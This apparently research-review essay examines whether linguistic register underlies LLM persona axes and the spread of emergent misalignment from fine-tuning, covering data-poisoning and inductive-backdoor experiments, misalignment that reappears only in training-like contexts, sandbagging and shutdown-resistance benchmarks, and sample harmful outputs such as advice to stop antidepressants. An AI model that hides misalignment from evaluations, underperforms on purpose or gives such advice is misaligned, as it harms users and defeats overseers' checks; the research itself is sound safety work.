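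Biber's dimensions don't capture the contrast between collective and individual personas, such as a hive and a teenager. A hive says "we" where a teenager says "I", but the tag list in *Neurobiber*, which follows Biber's, counts all first-person pronouns together. The individual-to-collective axis may still partly reflect register, since teenagers, comedians and procrastinators are informal as well as individual. In Llama, "amateur" is at the individual end and "synthesizer" at the collective end, and the same two roles are at opposite ends of Gemma's informal-to-systematic axis.

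Teachers and tutors address a learner, so their answers probably contain more questions and more uses of "you" and "should" than an archaeologist's. That would raise their scores on dimensions 1 and 4, but the contrast is closer to Halliday's tenor, the relationship between the participants. Empathetic and blunt personas differ in stance, which Biber's six dimensions were not designed to measure. Passionate speakers may use more emphatics, which count towards dimension 1.

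None of the leading axes corresponds to dimensions 3, 5 or 6. This is only weak evidence against a match because of how Lu and colleagues collected the answers. Every role answered the same questions in writing, with no shared surroundings to point at, so the roles had little reason to differ in how often they used phrases such as "over here". Similarly, if all of a model's answers are too explicit, as the benchmark suggests, comparing its roles with each other will not reveal it.

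Lu and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, and the resulting axes look more like registers. In Qwen and Llama, the third trait axis runs from casual, accessible and empathetic to technical, specialised and erudite, which is close to dimension 1. The second runs from literal and understated to metaphorical and eloquent. However, the list includes traits that describe ways of writing, such as "casual", "concise" and "poetic", so one would expect some of the axes to resemble registers.

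The choice of personas matters in other work too. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to a set of personas that included writing with emoji and in capital letters. The first axis ran from refusal to frustration, the second concerned cultural identity, and style appeared only on the third. This counts against register as the main way models distinguish personas, though emoji and capitals cover very little of register.

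### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the match, although most of the methods for one exist. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) is the closest work on the text side. It rewrote test questions in the styles of different personas and counted some of Biber's markers, but did not examine activations. The rewritten questions ranged from an eighth-grade to a twelfth-grade writing level, and nouns made up between 25 and 29% of the words. On the model side, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found the main axes among 171 emotion vectors in a base Gemma model and compared them with human ratings of the same emotions. The first axis, with 27% of the variance, ran from pleasant to unpleasant feelings. A test of register could follow the same method, using scores on the register dimensions in place of the ratings.

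With 275 roles and 1,200 answers each, Lu and colleagues' method yields up to 330,000 answers per model, and a fast tagger could count the markers in all of them. According to *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, the counts become stable at about 400 tokens, so one would pool short answers by the same role. Let s_rd be the average score of role r on dimension d and p_r its position on one persona axis. Then one fits

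p_r = a + Σ_d b_d s_rd + e_r

where e_r is the part of the position that the scores don't explain. R², the share of the variance that the scores do explain, measures the match. By chance alone, six irrelevant scores would explain about 1.5% of the variance among 400 vectors, and all 67 markers would explain about 17%. The fit therefore has to predict roles that the researchers kept out of it, including both vectors of any role that has two. Shuffling the scores among the roles gives a further baseline. One should also avoid picking the best-looking pair, because three axes in three models and six dimensions make 54 pairs, and two or three of them would pass the usual 5% test by luck.

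A high R² could still arise because bartenders are both informal and bartenders. To separate register from role, one can compare answers by the same role. For the answer of role r to question q,

p_rq = a_r + c_q + Σ_d b_d s_rqd + e_rq

The term a_r absorbs everything constant about the role, and c_q does the same for the question. If a bartender's more formal answers lie closer to the systematic end, the coefficients b_d stay large and the axis follows register. If the coefficients shrink to zero, the axis represents who is speaking, and register only correlates with that. Scores from single answers are noisy, which also shrinks the coefficients, so one would have to estimate the noise first, for example by comparing two halves of each long answer.

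Every role is asked about the same topics, but the answers still differ in topic, since a chef will mention food whatever the question. One remedy is to have a model rewrite each answer in another register while keeping its content, and then measure where the rewritten text lies on the axis. This requires no new role-play, because the base Gemma experiment showed that a model's activations on finished text are enough to find the axes. Running every text both with and without the instruction that names the role would be worthwhile, because Nadaf found that such an instruction changes the activations even when the words of the answer stay the same. Linguists measure register by counting features of the text, so that part of a persona cannot be register in their sense.

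One could also derive new dimensions from the role-played answers, adding markers for metaphor and separate counts for "I" and "we". *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) derived new dimensions for each of its datasets. Even a perfect match would only be a correlation, so the last step is to test it by steering the model. If the Assistant Axis is largely a register dimension, steering along it should change the dimension scores by about as much as the regression predicts. Steering along a direction for informational prose, found from web pages without any characters, should also make a model less likely to adopt the persona of Alex Carter.

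## Does the register of fine-tuning data change how far misalignment spreads?

A direct way to test the role of register is to keep the bad advice in a dataset the same, change its wording, and see whether the model still becomes broadly misaligned. Here are two invented answers, of 18 words each, to the person who wants to go back into the sauna with a nosebleed:

- Casual: "Yeah, just go back in. You don't need a doctor for a nosebleed, it'll stop on its own."
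- Clinical: "Continued use of the sauna is appropriate. Medical consultation for epistaxis is unnecessary, as bleeding resolves without treatment."

Both make the same dangerous recommendation with about the same confidence, so they differ mainly in register. Nobody appears to have trained two models on a pair of datasets like this. In the published experiments, register changes along with something else, usually format (prose, dialogue or code), length, or author (a person or a language model). Any of these could affect a model independently of register. For example, a long answer contains more tokens to learn from, and human writing may be harder for a chat model to imitate than another chat model's.

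### Bad advice rewritten as code

Bad medical, financial and sports advice tends to misalign models more strongly than insecure code does. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that format was the reason, since all three advice datasets consist of chat. To test this, they rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, trying to keep the content the same. They also converted a collection of unpopular aesthetic preferences into code, because it is harmless in itself but had misaligned models in earlier work.

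In the chat version of the preferences, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and it replies that it has a weakness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function called preferred_music_style(), and the model writes one that returns the same sentence. In one of the medical examples, the model wrongly tells a user that a new exercise routine and dietary supplements rule out donating blood for at least six months. In the code version of that example, the exercise and the supplements are fields in a program.

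The rewriting reduced misalignment in every model and dataset that Li and colleagues tested, by 52.5% on average. The code versions of the medical advice and aesthetic preferences misaligned models less than the chat versions did. For insecure code, the paper is unclear about which version misaligns models more. According to its introduction, advice causes more misalignment than code completion, but according to its results section, misalignment dropped after rewriting in all datasets, which would include insecure code rewritten as advice. If the results section is right, the similarity between the training format and the chat questions used for testing can't fully explain the differences in misalignment, because rewriting code as advice increases that similarity.

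The content also changed somewhat. In one of the insecure code examples, the original answer includes a faulty check on web addresses without mentioning the fault. The advice version openly plays down the harm, telling the user that the fault is fine and that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness". The medical data changed in the opposite direction, because a function that computes whether someone may give blood doesn't address a worried person or urge anyone to do anything.

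Part of the fall may also come from how researchers score answers. A model trained on code sometimes replies to an ordinary question with code, and the usual judge doesn't count such replies as misaligned. Wang and colleagues give this as one likely reason why insecure code misaligned GPT-4o less than bad advice did, along with differences in how they generated the two kinds of data. When they mixed good and bad examples, subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment once it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code had to reach 75%.

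### Directions from different formats

Li and colleagues also looked at whether different datasets misalign a model in the same way internally. For each misaligned model, they subtracted the average activation during aligned answers from the average during misaligned answers, which gives a direction for misalignment. Earlier work, which used only advice datasets, had found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the directions from different training data, and had concluded that models converge on a single representation of misalignment.

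The table compares the direction from bad medical advice with three others in Qwen2.5-32B. The cosines are averages over the layers.

| Compared dataset | Topic | Format | Cosine with medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences as chat | different | same | 0.80 |
| Medical advice as code | same | different | 0.46 |
| Aesthetic preferences as code | different | different | −0.12 |

In this model, changing the format alters the direction more than changing the topic does. The same bad medical advice still produces partly similar directions in both formats, with a cosine of 0.46, whereas two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. When both topic and format change, the resemblance disappears. Olmo-3.1-32B gave similar results, with a cosine of 0.77 between medical and financial advice but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure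 code.

Models trained on code give few misaligned answers, so their misalignment directions may be noisy, which would push cosines towards zero. A further test by Li and colleagues makes noise less likely to be the full explanation. They took an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, and removed the part of its activations that lay along a chosen direction. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%, whereas removing a direction that was mostly noise should have changed it little.

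Li and colleagues conclude that no single direction represents misalignment for all training data. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that one toxic persona feature was more active in all of its misaligned models, including the one trained on insecure code, because two directions can share a feature and still differ in most other respects.

### Misalignment that depends on context

Li and colleagues used eight chat questions to measure the effect of the code versions. A low rate of misaligned answers to such questions may mean that the model is hardly misaligned, or that it misbehaves mainly when writing code.

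*Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It reports that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide the problem instead of removing it. Models that had seemed safe on ordinary questions misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the context of their training data. The form of the data might then determine which prompts bring out harmful behavior more than how harmful that behavior is. A fair comparison of the models trained on casual and clinical sauna answers would therefore have to test each one with both casual and clinical questions.

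Context can also be evidence about the speaker. In the experiment with archaic bird names from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025), the fine-tuned model also named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

Another experiment in the same paper put the clue in the content rather than the vocabulary. The researchers trained a model on 90 facts about a person's life and tastes, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and fitted many people, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. This happened without a sinister tone in the answers, so misalignment can spread without an unusual register.

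### Four tasks and three topics

Prose and code are so different that we learn little about ordinary registers by comparing them. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used only chat data. They separately varied its domain, or topic (medicine, finance or sports), and its task, or what the answer is supposed to do (advise, tutor, critique or summarize). Domain corresponds closely to Halliday's field, and task is close to a text's purpose, which helps define its register. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the data for all twelve combinations, so the author doesn't vary.

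The bad answers look like this:

- Advice: someone who has taken an antidepressant for nine months and feels well hears that it is fine to simply stop.
- Tutoring: a mountain biker learns that hesitation causes most crashes and that one should ride at a speed that feels committed, even if it seems too fast.
- Critique: a forum post that tells new investors to put all their money into clean energy receives praise for its clear thesis.
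- Summary: a passage about the risks of owning too much of an employer's stock turns into a recommendation to do so.

Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each combination, using 4,100 examples, and tested it on prompts from all twelve. The table shows the results for OLMo-3-7B, averaged over all the test prompts, whatever their task or topic.

| Training data | Misalignment rate (%) |
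|---|---|
| By task: tutoring | 62.7 |
| By task: advice | 52.3 |
| By task: critique | 46.7 |
| By task: summary | 24.2 |
| By topic: finance | 47.9 |
| By topic: medicine | 46.1 |
| By topic: sports | 45.5 |

In OLMo, the choice of task changed the average by up to 38 points, and the choice of topic by about 2. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar range between tasks, from 22.7% for summaries to 69.4% for tutoring. The summary figures are not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers accepted milder examples for that task. They did so because bad summaries do harm by leaving out warnings, and the judge often missed these omissions. Without summaries, the gap between tasks in OLMo shrinks to 16 points, still much larger than the gap between topics.

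The task also affected where the misalignment appeared. Misalignment rates were typically highest when the test prompt had the same task as the training data, even if the topic was new. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because both can involve telling the user directly what to do.

This is the best available evidence that something like register affects the spread of misalignment. Tutoring and advice address the reader and use many directives, while a summary reports the content of another text. But the task also changes the model's stance, because a model that gives bad advice is itself recommending harm, while one that writes a bad summary is distorting someone else's recommendation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the grammar of advice matters or only the act of recommending.

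Some test prompts leave much more room for a harmful answer than others, and Askin and colleagues call this room the prompt's "EM surface". They had Claude Opus 4.7 rate it for 240 prompts on 29 topics, without seeing any answers. A user who has had enough of their husband and asks what to do leaves a lot of room, while a user who wants their grandmother's rules for cooking steak checked leaves very little. Prompts with higher ratings generally produced more misaligned answers. A low rate of misalignment on some kind of text may therefore mean only that this kind of text leaves little room for harmful answers.

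Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment in an artificial language, where they could control everything. They trained a small model from scratch on sequences of meaningless tokens. A domain was a set of items with rules for which item could follow which, and a task was a rule for choosing the answer, such as repeating the last item. Each task also had a second valid rule, such as repeating the first item, and the researchers treated answers that followed it as "misaligned". They first trained the model to follow the normal rules in every domain, then briefly fine-tuned it on the second rule for one task in one domain. In one of these experiments, answers that followed the second rule became 84 to 93 percentage points more common for that task in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the fine-tuning domain. Such answers hardly increased for one of the other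 tasks.

The artificial language has no tone, characters or harm. Its results suggest that the spread of fine-tuning's effects may generally depend on the task, with or without a persona. This makes the chat results weaker evidence about personas. It is less of a problem for the claim that form matters, because each artificial task began with its own label and ended with its own marker, like the greeting and signature of a letter, and the model could use these to recognise the task.

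Repair followed a different pattern. When Askin and colleagues gave the misaligned chat models good examples, nearly every combination of task and topic brought the misalignment rate close to zero. For example, a model that had learned to give bad medical advice could recover by learning to write honest summaries of financial texts.

### Web pages and model-written answers

Language models generated all the data in these experiments. Vetter and colleagues asked whether human writing can have the same effect. If the harmful features they had found come from web pages, training on the pages that most activate those features might bring out the bad behaviour.

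In a first, partly successful test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 pages for one of its features, with "Tell me about this" as the user's request. Activation rose for 21 of the 23 intended features, and eight of them were among the 200 features that rose most. But the models' answers often resembled web text and no longer answered the question.

They then built better datasets for three of the features: the jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, calls to collective action in Gemma 2 9B, and the language of abusive relationships in Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from the top 50,000 pages for each feature, they filtered out poor ones, had a model write a question that each remaining page could answer, and kept the 1,000 best pairs. In one version, GPT-4o-mini removed web debris from the page but kept its content and tone. In the other, it wrote an entirely new question and answer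 inspired by the page. As a control, the researchers did the same with random pages. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 at the highest learning rate.

| Training data | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human text from the selected pages | 4.6 | 32.1 |
| Human text from random pages | 1.7 | 37.1 |
| Model-written pairs based on the selected pages | 10.4 | 9.6 |
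| Model-written pairs based on random pages | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Fine-tuning on human text didn't produce coherent misalignment in any of the three models. In Llama, up to 83% of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on the model-written pairs did produce coherent misalignment, even when the pairs were based on another model's feature. Gemma 2 reached a rate of 10.8% after training on pairs based on the pages for Gemma 3's feature.

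Human text may be less harmless than it looks, because models trained on it give many incoherent answers, and only coherent answers can count as misaligned. Among Gemma 3's coherent answers, 6.7% were misaligned after training on human text from the selected pages and 2.7% after training on human text from random pages. For the model-written pairs, the rates were 11.5% and 4.3%. The dark content of the selected pages multiplied the rate by about two and a half for both kinds of text. The pattern isn't reliable, however, because in Gemma 2 human text from random pages led to a higher rate among coherent answers (11.1%) than human text from the selected pages (8.6%).

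Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the model-written pairs contributes more to their effect than the form does. That holds for Gemma 3, where random pages account for 4.0 of the 10.4 points, but in Gemma 2 at the same learning rate they account for 3.8 of 6.3 points, which is more than half. Across both models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected pages as with random ones (confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). Vetter and colleagues point out that the true uncertainty is larger, because the answers came from only eight questions and one training run per condition.

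It is unclear why the model-written pairs are so much more effective. The format may matter, since GPT-4o-mini wrote real answers to real questions. But the human texts also followed a question, so a user's turn followed by an assistant's turn isn't enough by itself. The phrasing may matter because it resembles what a chat model would write anyway. The speaker may also matter, since a fan page describes a villain in the third person, while an answer on the same theme can speak as one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the role of the assistant. On this view, descriptions of villains would have little effect however well a model phrased them. To separate these explanations, it would help to test question-and-answer pairs on dark themes written by people, and web pages on the same themes written by a language model.

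### Human mistakes

Wang and colleagues had already tried human-written answers, although not dark ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from public software, wrong solutions to maths problems, and a set of flawed questions and answers. Some items in that set broke OpenAI's content rules or referred to a graph that the model couldn't see. For comparison, they used secure functions, correct solutions and sound answers.

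After only five to ten training steps, many of the models became both incoherent and somewhat misaligned. Incoherence and misalignment rose together, and when the researchers excluded models above an incoherence limit, less than 1% of the remaining models' answers were misaligned. Models trained on bad human data were only slightly worse than those trained on good human data, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was not very active either. Wang and colleagues therefore think this is a different phenomenon, in which models produce garbled and provocative text that occasionally counts as harmful. In one case, a user asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, and a model trained on ordinary Python functions recommended a polite request, then a sign, and finally urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance.

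The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in four of the human datasets as lightly as possible. Many of the changes are hard to notice, but models trained on the rewritten answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found that model-written text caused more misalignment, but the two results are compatible if whether a human or a model wrote the text mainly affects coherence. A chat model can learn from text that resembles its own without losing the ability to answer questions. Whether it then becomes harmful depends on what the text says, and the rewritten maths and code contained little that was malicious. Wang and colleagues similarly explain the incoherence as a result of human text being too different from what the model would have written.

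These experiments don't show that human writing is safe. Incoherence began so early that the models that stayed coherent may have had very little training. The mistakes were also mostly honest, and on the mixture account, a wrong step in a proof suggests a careless author rather than a cruel one. Before fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, such as recommending suicide to people with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning it on examples of cheating at programming tasks, or even on benign human data, as much as tripled that rate while the model remained coherent, but only in areas where it had already misbehaved.

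Small differences in wording thus have measurable effects, and some of them are differences of register in the broad sense. But the effects here seem to come from how familiar the wording is to the model. A linguist could give a forum post and a chatbot's answer the same scores on every dimension of register, and one might still be much harder for the model to learn from.

### Length

*An Emergent Mirage* gives the clearest warning about surface properties. Its experiments used 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. In another run, they started and ended with the safe answers.

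The safe answers, which GPT-4o had written separately, were much longer than the risky ones. Trained on these safe answers, the model recovered from the risky ones within about 40 examples, and a second round of risky answers no longer misaligned it. When the researchers matched the lengths, this apparent immunity disappeared, and so did much of the apparent rapid recovery. The main results cover one model and one dataset, although the researchers saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

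Length probably can't explain every quick recovery. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been misaligned by insecure code and repaired it by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. GPT-4o had written both the secure and the insecure answers for the same tasks, so their lengths were presumably similar. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced the misalignment score to 0.5%. Like the repairs by Askin and colleagues, the health advice result suggests that good data doesn't have to match the register of the bad data.

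Length is a hard confound to avoid in research on register. Tutoring answers may well be longer than summaries, and web pages longer than chat replies. Matching the number of tokens removed much of the financial answers' effect, and it could also shrink any of the differences above.

### The same text with a different teacher

Misalignment can spread even when training supplies no example answers. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. When the grader rewarded incorrect advice or insecure code, the model became misaligned on unrelated questions too. Without examples, the model couldn't have copied the register of a bad adviser, but it could still have drifted into that register if answers written that way earned more reward.

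Askin and colleagues provide a cleaner separation using distillation. A teacher model reads a text and computes, at every token, how likely each possible next token is. The student model learns to match these probabilities instead of learning only which token came next. Researchers can therefore change the teacher while keeping the text the same.

The researchers used two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on bad medical tutoring and the other on bad sports summaries. Each version wrote a set of answers to the same prompts, and each served as the teacher for both sets. The table gives the student's average misalignment rate on four kinds of test prompt.

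| Teacher | Text from the tutoring model (%) | Text from the summary model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| Sports summaries | 12.8 | 16.4 |

Changing the teacher while keeping the text the same altered the rate by 35 to 40 points, but changing the text under the same teacher altered it by less than 4. The text is the same within each column, so no measure of register could have predicted the difference between the rows.

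The text still matters. When a misaligned version of Llama taught a student model on a broad range of everyday requests, the student's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 71.5%. With maths problems, the rate rose only to 31.8%, even though there were six times as many of them. Askin and colleagues describe the data as a gate that controls how much of the teacher's behaviour passes through.

Ordinary fine-tuning has no such channel, so the student learns only from the words, and the danger can be hard to detect in them. Askin and colleagues collected misaligned Llama models' answers to everyday requests and used a language model as a judge to remove those that were clearly unsafe or incoherent. Fine-tuning on the remaining answers produced students that were misaligned 29.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for their teachers. Some of the remaining answers may still have been slightly reckless,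 so the harmful signal could have been in their stance but too weak for the judge to detect.

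## Can register predict, before training, which data will make a model unsafe?

A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on new data would like to know the risk before training. A judge model that reads the data can miss the danger, so researchers have begun to look for measurements that predict it. Some predict whether a dataset will make a model harmful, and others predict which prompts will bring out the harm. Register looks more promising for predicting the prompts than for judging the dataset.

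### Distance from the training questions

Li and colleagues forecast which prompts a misaligned model will answer badly. They run the original model on every question in the training data, record the activation at each question's last token, and average these vectors to get a centre μ. For a test prompt with activation h,

distance = 1 − (h · μ) / (|h| |μ|)

where |h| is the length of the vector. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way. After fine-tuning, a judge scored how evil the model's answers to 822 real user prompts were, from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues had selected these prompts because a small model told to be evil could answer them in an evil way. They sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and compared each group's average distance with its average score.

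Prompts closer to the training data received more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the original models, it averaged −0.07, which means the pattern comes from the fine-tuning and not the prompts.

The correlation of −0.73 slightly overstates how well the method predicts. Averaging over groups hides the variation between single prompts, and the reported layer had the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, so part of the correlation may reflect how much room a prompt leaves for a bad answer. The insecure code dataset did not have this problem.

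A more basic limit is that the centre is calculated from the questions alone. Two datasets with the same questions have the same centre, even if the answers are correct in one and dangerous in the other, so a test prompt's distance from the centre is the same for both datasets. The distance can therefore predict where harm will appear only if we already know that the data are harmful.

The distance seems to partly reflect register. Li and colleagues found that the medical, financial and sports datasets lie close together and far from the code datasets. But the distance doesn't capture fine differences in wording. When they paraphrased a question or added random tokens to its end, the evil score of the answers varied widely, and the distance hardly predicted these changes (correlations between −0.23 and +0.07). A direction they fitted to the misaligned model's own scores did better (0.33 to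 0.75), but fitting it requires the misaligned model.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also worked from the questions alone. They took the original model's activation a_i for each test question and computed

(a_i · d_j)²

for 150 random directions d_j. A regression on these numbers explained 20 to 50% of the variance in how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers were, on questions that the regression had not been fitted to. This is a forecast about new questions for a model that already exists, since the regression learns from that model's scores on other questions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the original model can't be the whole explanation, because then every bad dataset would produce the same pattern of scores.

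### Including the answers

To tell a dangerous dataset from a harmless one with the same questions, a measurement has to include the answers. One candidate is the persona vector of Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025). As Li and colleagues describe it, this is the difference between a model's activations after an instruction to be evil and after an instruction to be kind. With such a vector v, one could score a dataset of n examples by its average projection

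P = (1/n) Σ_i (h_i · v) / |v|

where h_i is now the original model's average activation over the i-th answer. Subtracting the same score for the model's own answers to the same questions would remove most of the effect of topic. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) followed a related idea. According to Zhang and colleagues, they compared training data, including the answers, with a harmful direction in the model and concluded that a shared geometry pushes the model's output towards harm.

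Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, simulate training instead of scoring the data. They average the original model's activations at the last token of each training example and add a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answers test questions:

h′ = h + α · (average over the training data)

This method steers the model in a direction taken from the dataset. It took between a tenth and about a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning. The main tests used data that looked innocent but was designed to give Qwen3-14B a particular preference.

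| Favourite | Original model (%) | Forecast (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecast was good for two of the four, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also report the best result over a range of α, but a developer who doesn't know the outcome can't choose α that way. Still, a keyword search and a language model that judged the content both forecast zero for all four.

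The method was less informative about harm. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on secure code raised its rate of unsafe answers from 41% to 48%, and insecure code raised it to 45%. The method had forecast 45% for both. It was right that the two datasets would have similar effects in this model, but the experiment included no matched pair in which one dataset was dangerous and the other was safe.

OpenAI's toxic persona feature does separate such twins, but only after training. Wang and colleagues found that the feature's activation had already risen when 5% of the training data was bad, although their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and showed 0% misalignment on the same tests. A developer could use such a feature as an early warning, perhaps after a trial run on a small sample, but not to predict the result before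 any training.

### Having a language model read the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of forecasting so far in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on selections from 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy and resisting shutdown, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind. A failure counts as having emerged if it increases significantly and by more than the drift seen after training on harmless questions and answers. A forecaster receives a model, a dataset and a kind of failure, and estimates the probability that the failure will emerge.

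Strong language models are bad at estimating this probability. Seventeen leading models had AUROC scores between 0.48 and 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a case in which the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than a case in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Models that forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than guessing.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the task. One language model inspects samples of the dataset and reports any pattern of bad behaviour. Another rates how coherently that pattern pushes towards the failure in question (γ). The highest such rating across all 16 failures measures how broadly harmful the data are (B). The formula adds how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs (r) and how often the original model already shows it (b):

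p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁r + β₂γ + β₃B + β₄b))

The weights β come from weaker models and other datasets. On five stronger models and nine new datasets, the forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.80 and an average squared error of 0.134. Failures emerged in 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have given an error of 0.173. The improvement is moderate, and multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in conversation.

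Most of the formula's predictive power came from B, the rating of breadth. B depends on whether bad behaviour in the data looks like a deliberate trait, which is a judgement about character. The formula does not measure register, so nobody knows whether including it would improve the predictions.

### A register distance

A register forecast could start from how far new training data lie from the way the assistant normally writes. Let m_d be the average score of the new answers on register dimension d, a_d the average score of the assistant's usual answers, and σ_d the standard deviation of those usual answers. Over D dimensions, the register distance is

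R = √[ (1/D) Σ_d ((m_d − a_d) / σ_d)² ]

A value of 1 means the data typically lie one standard deviation from the assistant's normal prose. One would again join short answers into blocks of about 400 tokens.

The table shows this calculation for three of Biber's dimensions and four datasets. All the scores are invented. The assistant's average scores on the three dimensions are −4, −2 and 2, with standard deviations of 8, 2 and 4.

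| Dataset | 1. Involved | 2. Narrative | 4. Argumentation | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct health advice | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous health advice | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Sarcastic columns | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bedtime stories | 4 | 8 | −2 | 3.0 |

If the scores were anything like this, R would flag the sarcastic columns, which is reasonable because many of GPT-4o's harmful features involve sarcasm. But it would also rank the bedtime stories as the most dangerous dataset and rate the dangerous advice as ordinary. R measures only the size of a shift in register, so it can't distinguish a shift towards villainy from one towards fairy tales.

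One remedy for the bedtime stories is to have the original model answer the requests in the training data and use its answers as the reference. The model would then write stories too, so the distance would be small. This wouldn't help with the dangerous advice, because the model's own advice is in nearly the same register.

Human writing could also cause false alarms. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that ChatGPT varies less between registers than people do. This lower variation makes σ_d small, which inflates R for almost anything a person wrote.

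Averages hide some differences as well. A dataset that is half slang and half legal prose could have the same average scores as the assistant. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* compares whole distributions instead, over all 67 markers. It uses a function k(x, y) that is 1 when two texts have identical counts and falls towards 0 as they differ. For collections X and Y,

MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

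which is 0 if the collections match exactly. The study also compares random samples of the human texts with each other, to show how large a distance arises by chance. A register forecast could use both ideas with the assistant's usual answers as one of the collections.

The same calculation can predict which kinds of prompt will draw harmful answers. For each kind, we would score the original model's answers and measure their distance from the training answers instead of from the assistant's average. If harm follows register, a model trained on dangerous tutoring should behave worst on prompts that it would normally answer with something like a tutorial. The experiments with different tasks and formats suggest this, though register was never the only thing that differed.

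### Same register, opposite result

It is hardest to predict whether data will make a model harmful when the datasets are matched. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice that answered the same questions, and only the incorrect advice misaligned it. Domingues and colleagues trained open models on 12 such pairs of datasets and found almost no increase in misbehaviour in models trained on the good versions.

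If a register measure gives both datasets in each pair the same score, any forecast based only on that score must also be the same for both, even though one dataset produces a harmful model and the other doesn't. On a test made up of such pairs, every such forecast has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. More data or more dimensions would help only if they revealed a difference between the two datasets.

A defender of register can reply that the two sets do differ, in countable stance markers such as hedges. The difference might be invisible in a single answer and still be clear in a dataset. Imagine that correct answers contain 8 hedges per 1,000 words and dangerous ones 6, with a standard deviation of 15 between answers. With 6,000 answers in each set, the standard error of the difference is

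15 × √(2/6,000) ≈ 0.27

so a gap of 2 is about seven standard errors. A program could tell the datasets apart with near certainty.

The reply is right that the sets can probably be told apart, but a forecast also needs the difference to mean the same thing in the next dataset. The harmful data of Chen and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. In one dataset, the assistant hides its uncertainty, predicting a 15% fall in the market without hedging. In another, it deliberately does poor work on programming tasks and plays down its ability with phrases such as "a bit complex". A rule that treats missing hedges as a danger sign would flag the overconfident financial advice but miss the sabotaged code. OpenAI's subtly wrong answers raise a similar difficulty, because they misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than the cartoonish ones did, even though they probably sound more like good advice.

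Researchers could determine how much the markers matter by editing the matched sets until hedges, certainty adverbs and modal verbs were equally frequent in both, without changing what the answers recommend, and then training on them again. If the dangerous set still misaligned the model and the correct one did not, those markers could not be the reason. This result seems likely, since the editing would leave the bad advice in place.

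Register might predict which of two datasets will make a model unsafe when their requests differ, as in the security-course control. A measure that covers the requests could distinguish the two versions of the insecure code, though its result might depend on the word "security" rather than on what makes the model unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues found that two matched datasets both caused broad misalignment. The datasets contained chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answers and the other with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment. People wrote both sets of answers, and human-written text of any quality can disrupt a chat model's behavior.

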